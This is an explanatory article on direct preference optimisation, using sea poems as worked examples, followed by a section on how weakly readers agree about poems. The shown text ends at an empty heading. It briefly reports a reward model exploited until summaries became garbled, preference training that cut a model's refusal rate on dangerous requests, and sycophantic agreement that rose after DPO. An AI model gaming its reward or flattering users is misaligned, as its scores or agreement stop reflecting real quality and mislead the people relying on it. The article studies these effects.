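# Direct preference optimisation and why poetry and other matters of taste resist it

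## What are preference labels, and why are language models trained on them?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between two texts. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the training then raises the probability of the marked answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to the reinforcement learning developers had used until then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) dates its spread to the last months of 2023, when the makers of two openly released models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, got good results from it by training in smaller steps.

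A preference label is a mark showing which of two texts a person, called a rater, preferred. The two texts and their label together form a preference pair. The label carries very little information because it records only which text won. Earlier training methods and their limits help explain why developers train on such labels anyway.

### Base models and post-training

A language model calculates how likely each token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a given text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model.

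A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer requests. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and ended with stray facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on a Llama 3.1 model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

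A bigger problem than untidy answers is that a model that predicts text well reproduces both the good and the bad in what people write. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good predictor should repeat it about half the time, which nobody wants from an assistant. Similarly, they say a model should be familiar with common programming mistakes, but should draw on the rare, expert code in its training data when it writes a program. Likewise, if most of the poems on the web are ordinary, an accurate predictor of poems will mostly write ordinary ones.

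*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adds that the usual training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. That ranking holds for summaries, the paper's subject, but in a poem the choice of synonym may matter most.

### Learning from written examples

The most direct remedy is to show the model good answers. In supervised fine-tuning, people write answers to a set of prompts and the model trains on them by next-token prediction as before, but it is scored only on its predictions of the words in the answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The company hired 40 contractors through a screening test, and their answers covered about 13,000 prompts.

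Training a model on written examples depends on the skill of the people who write them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it built a family of chat models, reports that many of the team at first preferred written examples, because they give a model far more to learn from than a choice between answers does. They found that the writing varied a great deal between contractors, that the fine-tuned model learned from the poor examples as well as the good ones, and that the skill of the best contractors limited the model's own. For poetry, the limit would be the best poem a contractor can write to order.

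### Choosing instead of writing

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. *Llama 2* compares this to art, where few of us are accomplished artists but we can still appreciate and criticise a painting. Rafailov and colleagues also observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

Suppose that someone asks a model for a short poem about the sea in winter, and the model produces two. One rhymes:

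> The winter sea is cold and grey,
> The summer boats have gone away,
> Yet every wave that leaves the shore
> Comes singing back to us once more.

The other is in free verse:

> November. The pier is shut.
> Someone has chained the deckchairs together
> as if, left alone,
> they would walk in.

Most people would need some time to write either of these poems, but only a few seconds to say which they like more. The rater's choice produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem.

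Raters can compare two poems without agreeing on what a particular score means. If they instead marked each poem from one to five, one reader might give a four where another would give a three, and the same reader may grow stricter over an afternoon. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and treat ratings as supplementary, and Stiennon and colleagues also chose comparisons for their summaries.

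A preference label records only which poem the reader preferred, so a reader who thinks both sea poems are dreadful and a reader who loves them both can give the same label. The label also tends to omit how strongly the reader preferred the winner. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raters placed each choice on an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, the developers then reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training.

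There is some evidence that training on choices can make a model's work better than the written examples it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of posts on the website Reddit. Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on these choices to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on choices wrote longer summaries, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred the summaries of the larger of these two models about 65% of the time. The standard to beat was modest, because the people who wrote the posts had also written the summaries, and they were not professionals. The researchers could not afford to test an equal quantity of really good written examples. The experiment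 therefore shows that training on choices can improve a model beyond the examples it started from, but not how far. Recognising the better of two poems also takes skill, and the experiment does not show whether the people choosing would have it.

### From choices to scores

To turn separate choices into a measure of quality, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings are based on the same mathematics. Bradley also wrote about taste in the literal sense, in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*.

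The formula gives each text a score, and the chance that a text wins a comparison depends on the two scores. If poem A has score *a* and poem B has score *b*, then

> P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Let the rhymed poem have a score of 2 and the free-verse poem a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) comes to 0.73. The rhymed poem has a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give exactly the same answer, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give each poem an even chance, a difference of 2 gives the stronger one 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

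In practice, developers have the raters' choices and want the scores, so they use the formula in reverse. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the rhymed poem, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1. But nobody can poll 100 raters on every poem a model might write, and raters haven't yet compared a newly written poem with any others. Developers therefore need a way to predict a poem's score from its words.

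### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces that prediction and then trains the language model on it. OpenAI used it to train the first version of ChatGPT. RLHF has three steps, which Ouyang and colleagues described for their GPT-3 experiment.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, as above. It gives the model the habit of answering, so that there are answers worth comparing.

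In the second step, raters compare the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to return a single number for a text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this step. Training begins with poor scores and corrects them pair by pair. The error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores the rhymed poem 2 and the free-verse poem 1, and the rater chose the rhymed poem, the error is 0.31. If the rater chose the free-verse poem, the error is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction, raising the free-verse poem's score and lowering the rhymed poem's. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score poems that no rater has seen.

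The third step needs no raters. The language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 in this case), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores are for whole answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match a fixed text one token at a time and doesn't push it away from bad answers.

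Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred the newly trained one 85% of the time. Raters whose labels were not used in training favoured it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues caution that their model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not human values at large.

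The third step goes wrong if nothing constrains it. A reward model is an approximation learned from a limited number of comparisons, and a language model trained hard enough against it will find badly written texts that score well. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately let this happen. Their model's summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. When a Reddit user wrote about wanting to take up gymnastics, the over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate and a girlfriend followed nearly the same garbled template, and most ended with a plea for help.

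The usual safeguard is a penalty for drift. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the reference model, and compare the two as training goes on. For each text that the model in training writes, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gives that text and the probability the reference model gives it. The average of this quantity over the model's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. Developers multiply the penalty by a setting called beta (β) and subtract it from the reward:

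> reward = score − β × log(probability now / probability under the reference model)

If training has made the rhymed sea poem ten times as likely as it was, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. Multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.23, which is subtracted from the poem's score. A smaller β reduces the penalty and so lets the model change more.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model near the sort of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted, and to discourage it from settling on a single type of answer. The second purpose matters more for poems than for most things, since a person who asks for ten poems about the sea wants ten different poems. DPO keeps the penalty and the Bradley–Terry formula but does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

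### Tasks with a checkable answer

Some tasks don't need a rater because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, a proof is valid, or a sum is correct. Developers can then reward the model for correct answers, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes it as the main area of new work in post-training, though it has mostly been added to preference training rather than replacing it. The developers of Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a mixture of checkable problems and reward models built on preferences.

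Lambert uses poems as an example of what such checks cannot assess. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both returned rhymed quatrains under the same title, and Lambert asked which poem was better and how anyone would tell. That question has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States.

Some features of a poem can be checked. A computer can confirm that the rhymed sea poem has four lines, rhymes in couplets and mentions the sea. The free-verse poem has no rhymes and never uses the word "sea", but neither fact makes it the worse poem. Beyond formal features, readers' judgments are the only way to assess a poem. A summary falls between a proof and a poem, because people may disagree about its emphasis but can check it against its source for errors.

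Those verdicts enter the training through the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that each of the two sea poems has a single hidden score, the same for every reader, and that apart from chance the difference between the scores explains everyone's choice. Suppose again that 73 readers out of 100 choose the rhymed poem. All 100 may have much the same taste, find the rhymed poem somewhat better, and waver because the two are close. Or 73 of them may choose rhyme every time and the other 27 free verse. The formula gives a difference of 1 in both cases. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that standard DPO takes preferences to be uniform across raters. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but expected more difficulty where people disagree about what a model should do.

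## How does DPO turn a choice between two texts into a change in the model?

Rafailov and colleagues found that developers can leave out RLHF's reward model, because a language model and its reference model together imply a score for any text. DPO adjusts the language model until its implied scores fit the raters' choices. Several of the method's known weaknesses come from its derivation, which takes a few lines of algebra.

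### The best model for a given score

In its last step, RLHF looks for the model whose texts have the highest average score after the penalty for drift. Write p(y) for the probability that a model gives to a text y, and ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to the same text. Both depend on the prompt, which the formulas below leave out. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the texts the model writes, of

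> score(y) − β × log(p(y) / ref(y))

RLHF approaches the maximum by trial and error, but the maximum also has an exact formula. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, goes through the algebra line by line. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and brings everything inside one logarithm. The task is now to minimise the average of

> log( p(y) / (ref(y) × exp(score(y) / β)) )

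The denominator is the reference model's probability for a text, multiplied by a factor that grows with the text's score. If these products added up to 1 over all possible texts, they would be a set of probabilities, and the average would be the KL divergence of p from that set. They don't add up to 1, so the next step is to divide each of them by their total, Z. The average then equals a KL divergence minus log Z. Nothing in p affects Z, so the best model is the one that brings the divergence to zero by matching those probabilities exactly:

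> best p(y) = ref(y) × exp(score(y) / β) / Z

The best model gives each text its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that is larger for higher-scoring texts. A smaller β strengthens this effect. Suppose two poems are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, so that it would be preferred in 73% of comparisons. With β at 1, the best model is 2.7 times as likely to write the higher-scoring poem as the other. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

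Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰ different texts of thirty tokens, roughly the length of the two sea poems.

### Reading a score off the model

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Given a score, it yields the best model; given a model, it yields the score for which that model would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

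> score(y) = β × log(p(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z

A poem's implied score is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the poem has become since the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every poem written to that prompt. Z is still in the formula and still impossible to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and when one score is subtracted from the other the Z terms cancel:

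> P(A beats B) = σ( β × log(p(A) / ref(A)) − β × log(p(B) / ref(B)) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Applying it to the difference between the two rewards is a shorter way to write the Bradley–Terry formula. Z cancels only because both poems answer the same prompt and so have the same Z.

In theory, the substitution loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any pattern of preferences the Bradley–Terry model can describe can be expressed as ratios between some language model's probabilities and its reference model's. The implied scores may differ from a reward model's by a constant for each prompt, but this changes neither the probability that one text is preferred to another nor which language model is best.

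What remains is to fit these probabilities to the raters' choices. The error for each pair, which developers call the loss, is the same as in training a reward model:

> margin = β × [ log(p(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / ref(rejected)) ]
>
> loss = −log σ(margin)

Lambert writes this in four lines of code. For each pair, the program uses four log-probabilities, one for each text under each of the two models. The two from the reference model never change. Ideally, the reference model generated both texts. When the texts come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the chosen texts and use the result as the reference model, so that those texts are not extremely improbable at the start.

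β now has a slightly different job from the one it has in RLHF, where it sets the price of drift. In DPO it sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. For a margin of 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 1 if β is 1 and by 10 if β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the model travel further before the loss is satisfactory.

### What one training step does

To reduce the loss, the training program works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the log-probability of each text, then moves all the parameters a little. For one pair, the step is proportional to

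> β × weight × (direction that makes the chosen text likelier − direction that makes the rejected text likelier)

The weight is the probability, according to the current implied scores, that the rejected text would beat the chosen one. When the rejected poem scores much higher, the weight is close to 1 and the step is large. Once the chosen poem scores much higher, the weight is close to 0 and the pair has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

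A poem's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. The training step therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen poem, whether or not that token affected the reader's choice. Someone may have picked the free-verse sea poem only for its deckchairs, but the step also makes the model more likely to open a poem with "November". It takes many pairs to separate the features readers like from those that happened to appear alongside them.

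The model uses the same parameters for every text it writes, so the step also changes the probability of poems that no rater has seen. DPO relies on this to improve the model's writing in general, rather than only changing the probabilities of a few thousand stored texts.

### A worked example with the sea poems

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a reader chooses the free-verse poem over the rhymed one. Suppose also that the reference model gives the free-verse poem a log-probability of −42 and the rhymed poem −40. Any particular poem has a tiny probability, but the difference of 2 means that the reference model is 7.4 times as likely to write the rhymed poem.

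Training begins with an exact copy of the reference model, so neither poem's probability has changed yet and the margin is 0. The loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with these values, even if the reference model gives one text a much higher probability than the other.

After some training, the log-probability of the chosen free-verse poem has risen by 1 to −41, and that of the rejected rhymed poem has fallen by 2.5 to −42.5. The margin is therefore 0.1 × (1 + 2.5) = 0.35. The loss has dropped to 0.533 and the weight to 0.41. The model is now 2.7 times as likely to write the free-verse poem as it was at the start, which is presumably what the reader wanted.

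Training could instead move the log-probabilities to −43 for the chosen poem and −46 for the rejected one. The first has fallen by 1 and the second by 6, so the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. This is the better outcome by the measure that training uses, although the model is now only 37% as likely as before to write the poem the reader chose.

| | Chosen poem (free verse) | Rejected poem (rhymed) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
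|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen poem rises | −41 | −42.5 | 0.35 | 0.533 | 0.41 |
| Both poems fall | −43 | −46 | 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.38 |

### Why chosen texts can become less likely

The case in the last row of the table happens in real training runs. Lambert shows one for a small Olmo model with a billion parameters, in which the margin widens as it should while the log-probability of the chosen texts drifts down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that log-probabilities fell for both chosen and rejected texts on test pairs the model had not trained on.

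Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if both texts in a pair become less likely, something else becomes more likely. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to texts as good as the chosen one, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

To see where the probability goes, researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability shifted to variants such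 as lower-case "yes".

Razin and colleagues explain the displacement by how similar the two texts are. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a DPO step moves the model's output towards the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the subtraction removes most of it, and the remainder may point towards "Yes". For longer texts, they calculated a similarity score from the model's internal representations and found that it identified the pairs that contributed most to the displacement.

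The effect can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than the more common remedy of adding a supervised fine-tuning term that directly rewards the chosen text.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a more general rule. To a close approximation, a training step makes a text more likely if it wins more often than the implied scores predict, and less likely if it wins less often. A poem that wins 60% of its comparisons can therefore lose probability if the implied scores predict a 70% win rate.

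None of these papers measured the effect on poems. But the two poems in a preference pair often come from one model answering one prompt, and may be as alike as the goldfish quatrains in Lambert's example. According to Razin and colleagues, displacement is strongest when the two texts in a pair are similar. Both poems would then lose probability to poems that no reader has compared with anything.

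### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. They compared it mainly with RLHF using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time.

In the most controlled test, a version of GPT-2 was trained to continue the openings of film reviews positively. A classifier that labelled text as positive or negative supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true score of every text. They ran 22 training runs with different settings and compared the methods' scores at each level of KL divergence from the reference model. DPO scored highest at every level, even against a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's true scores, so it optimised their shared objective more efficiently, at least on this small problem. The objective was crude, since a review only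 had to be positive to score well.

For the second task, they used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries, and preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. These figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, where the choice is more random, DPO's results declined much less than PPO's, which could fall to the level of the untrained model.

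People also compared the two methods' summaries directly and chose DPO's 58% of the time, though they often disagreed with one another. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the question mentioned conciseness and 47% when it did not. Since the method GPT-4 placed ahead changed with the wording of the question, the gap between 61% and 57% looks less reliable.

Rafailov and colleagues then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarise. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, while PPO's did so 26% of the time. Both methods did worse on this unfamiliar material than on Reddit posts, but DPO kept its lead.

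The third task was to answer a single message from a user. The training data were Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of answers with one labelled as preferred. Among the methods that need little computation, only DPO produced answers that improved on the preferred ones in the data, according to GPT-4. It roughly matched a method that needs far more computation, in which the model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the best. The one available PPO model did no better than its base model, so it did not provide a useful comparison.

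None of the three tasks tested literary quality. Two of them rewarded text for being accurate, concise or helpful, and the third only required film reviews to be positive.

### What DPO saves and what it loses

DPO mostly saves effort and computing, because it needs no reward model and, once the pairs exist, the language model doesn't have to write anything during training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, show how much computing that writing can take. When they trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, they used 20 groups of processors to generate answers and 8 to learn from them, and the 8 still spent 75% of their time waiting. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so poems would take far less computing, but the model would still have to generate them.

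In exchange, DPO gives up the reward model's ability to score new texts. RLHF can respond to what the language model currently writes, including newly acquired bad habits. DPO uses a fixed file of pairs, and the labels become less relevant to the model's writing as it moves away from the texts in that file. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) compares the data each method needs. For a simplified class of models, its guarantee for DPO requires pairs that cover everything any model in the class might write, while a cautious form of RLHF requires pairs that cover only the writing of the model it is meant to match.

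DPO also gives the model a harder task than reward modelling does. A reward model only has to tell good answers from bad ones, whereas a model trained with DPO has to learn to generate good ones. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that writing well is harder than judging, for models as well as for people, and its experiments indicate that DPO needs a larger model to do equally well.

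The derivation also assumes that a language model can give any probability to any text. Real models have a limited number of parameters, and changing the probability of one poem changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if no setting of the parameters can reproduce the raters' true scores, DPO finds a compromise that may differ from the model RLHF would have found.

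Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question the equivalence itself. They proved that the two methods pursue equivalent objectives only if, for every pair,

> log ref(chosen) − log ref(rejected) > −(score(chosen) − score(rejected)) / β

where the scores are the raters' true ones. The condition holds when RLHF's best model gives the chosen text the higher probability. For the sea poems the left side is −2, so with β at 0.1 the free-verse poem needs a lead of more than 0.2 points, enough to win 55% of comparisons. If only 52% of readers prefer it, the best model under RLHF is still likelier to write the rhymed poem.

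DPO's loss can fall while the rejected text remains more likely than the chosen one. If training moves the log-probability of the free-verse poem to −41.5 and that of the rhymed poem to −40.5, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.644, but the model is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected poem. Yang and colleagues argue that training can get stuck before the order changes, because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. For the sea poems the slowdown would be slight, since the weight is still 0.45 when the two poems become equally likely. It would matter more if the chosen poem were twice as long as the rejected one. Its log-probability might then start 40 lower, and the weight would fall to 0.02 before the order changed.

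This objection to DPO is weaker than the word "conditional" suggests. When the condition fails, RLHF's best model also gives the rejected text the higher probability, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because β holds it close to a reference model that gives that text a much higher probability. Their theorem requires the best model to give the chosen text the higher probability, but the original derivation doesn't. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, DPO's loss is lowest at the same model that is best under RLHF. The proof is more useful as a warning to developers that a falling loss doesn't mean the model is now more likely to write the chosen poem than the rejected one.

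Yang and colleagues also propose a corrected method, which requires a larger margin where the reference model gives the texts low probability. On a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, the corrected method raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 13.5% to 26.6%. Standard DPO achieved most of that gain, reaching 25.1%.

### DPO in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

Lambert recalls that DPO was as exciting to work on in 2024 as reinforcement learning was in 2025 or tool use in 2026. Developers of open models still use DPO, but usually as a short stage alongside much longer training on tasks with checkable answers, and some leave it out.

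Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable tasks, and reported gains at each stage. For the DPO stage, they used 200,000 prompts. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer to each prompt, and a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. No rater compared the two answers, because the method assumed that the larger model's would generally be better.

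Olmo 3 was trained this way because further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone made it worse. The same answers became useful again when paired with bad ones, since the difference between two texts can teach a model something that the better text alone cannot. For mathematics and code, it is reasonable to treat the larger model's answer as the better one without labelling each pair. It is much less clear that a larger model also writes the better poem.

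Training on pairs like these can also change a model in ways nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the smaller Olmo 3 model simply agreed with the user at each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs chosen by model size produced more agreement than training only on pairs a GPT model had judged.

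Other recipes put DPO in different places:

- *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers ran DPO briefly, after training it to imitate a stronger model and before reinforcement learning.
- *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) puts it last, after five stages of reinforcement learning against a reward model. This final stage used only about a thousand pairs, with β at 0.1.
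- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model made of many sub-networks, only some of which handle each token. Its developers reused the Olmo pairs and at first got a model that did worse on benchmarks than before. They had to switch off the mechanisms that spread work evenly between the sub-networks before DPO helped.

Developers who have dropped DPO have often kept using comparisons between answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how the chip company Nvidia trained a model with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then on software engineering, and then with RLHF. For a related Nvidia model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an RLHF stage in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a generative reward model, which reasons in words before judging, compares every pair. DeepSeek's summary of how it trained its V4 models mentions no preference stage.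 The company trained specialist models in separate fields by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them into one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes DPO as a cheaper descendant of RLHF, and all its experiments start from models that already follow instructions.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, gives the most detailed recipe without DPO. The team trained a base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, ordered largely by how easily the model could exploit the reward. Mathematics and code came soon after supervised fine-tuning because a computer can check the answers, and RLHF came last because a preference score is the easiest to exploit. For RLHF, the team took only the prompts from about 76,000 items in the collection of Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues had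 used for DPO. They ignored the raters' labels and had an existing reward model score the new answers.

RLHF had its largest effect on creative writing, where it raised the model's win rate against an early GPT-4 model, as judged by an AI, from 38.6% to 53.0%. The base model's original developers had reached 60.3% with their own post-training. Creative writing was the only benchmark on which Amazon's version scored lower than theirs, and Chang and colleagues note that they had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

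## How far do readers agree on which of two poems is better?

When ordinary readers compare two short literary texts, they choose the same one only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Readers trained in writing agree more often. Agreement can be high when the texts differ greatly in quality or the question is narrow, but preference pairs often meet neither condition, since one model may have written both poems for the same prompt.

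### Agreement on summaries

Rafailov and colleagues measured agreement while comparing DPO's summaries of Reddit posts with those of PPO. Their raters were 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford. Two raters chose the same summary 87% of the time when one set of summaries was much worse than the other, but 65% of the time when DPO's summaries were compared with PPO's best.

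These percentages look better than they are, because two people who choose at random agree half the time. If a share *p* of readers prefers the first text, then

> P(two raters agree) = p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p)

If readers split 60 to 40 between two poems, two readers chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). An even split would give 50%, so the agreement rate between two readers hardly reflects a clear majority.

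By the same formula, two raters would have agreed only 51% of the time if readers had split 58 to 42 on every pair, in line with DPO's overall win rate. They agreed 65% of the time, so many pairs must have had a clearer winner, sometimes DPO's summary and sometimes PPO's.

### Correcting for chance

Researchers usually report a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, for which *CWF* (2026), a paper on popular science writing, gives the formula

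> α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

If raters disagree on 35% of pairs, and would disagree on 50% if they chose at random, then α is 1 − 0.35/0.50, or 0.30. By the same calculation, the 87% agreement on summaries of very different quality gives 0.74. As *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, a value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters systematically disagree. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with scores as well as choices.

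Many studies report kappa instead, which makes a similar correction. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss' kappa is for more. A weighted kappa treats ratings of four and five as a smaller disagreement than ratings of one and five.

### How many votes it takes

Developers can reduce the effect of chance by asking several people about each pair and recording the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of all readers prefer the free-verse sea poem. A single rater picks it 60% of the time. With three raters, all three pick it with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so most of the three pick it about 65% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

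| Split among all readers | Two raters agree | Vote of 3 finds the majority side | Vote of 11 finds it | Raters needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 51% | 57% | 63% | about 270 |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 65% | 75% | about 65 |
| 73 to 27 | 61% | 82% | 95% | 11 |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 97% | over 99% | 3 |

When readers split 60 to 40 between two poems, it takes many votes to find out which one the majority prefers. Collecting 65 votes on each of the 65,000 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset would have taken more than four million judgements. The figure of 65 also assumes that the raters are a random sample of readers and vote independently. Even a perfect vote shows only which poem more people prefer. That poem may not be the better one, and 40% of readers still prefer the other.

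### Agreement on poems and stories

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, asked 60 people to choose between short literary texts. The 2,000 pairs came from old and modern fiction, amateur stories, poems and some text by language models, mostly in snippets of about 150 words. Three people judged each pair. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.14 and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 between groups of raters. If readers had only two options and used them equally often, a kappa of 0.14 would mean two readers agreed on 57% of pairs.

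Poems were a small part of this collection, and most pairs contained texts on different subjects. A reader may have chosen a passage about dragons over one about a divorce with little regard for how well either was written. DPO's preference pairs avoid that problem because both texts answer the same prompt.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) controlled the subject by giving writers and language models the same instructions for a prose excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Readers then chose between a human's excerpt and a model's. Agreement on the quality of the writing, measured by kappa, was only 0.08 among 516 general readers with a college education, compared with 0.41 among 28 readers from graduate writing programmes.

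When the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, which removed most of its detectable habits, the trained readers' kappa rose to 0.67, while the general readers' reached only 0.12. A shared dislike of machine-made clichés therefore seems unlikely to explain the trained readers' agreement. Training in writing evidently gives people more of a common standard, but the figures don't show whether these readers notice more in a text or have merely learned to like the same things.

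Studies with experienced raters and written criteria mostly fall in between:

- For Arabic poems, *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) reports a weighted kappa between two raters of 0.59 for poetic quality and 0.54 for coherence.
- *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) used assessors who had marked creative writing before, on the same scale. Their weighted kappa for stories was 0.48, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.58.
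- In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five experts ranked 40 sets of three poems by how natural they seemed. Alpha was 0.38, although the experts as a group clearly placed the unguided model's poems below the human ones.

The Korean result shows that a panel can detect a large difference between two sources of poems even when its members often disagree about particular poems, which are what DPO learns from.

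### Why some studies find high agreement

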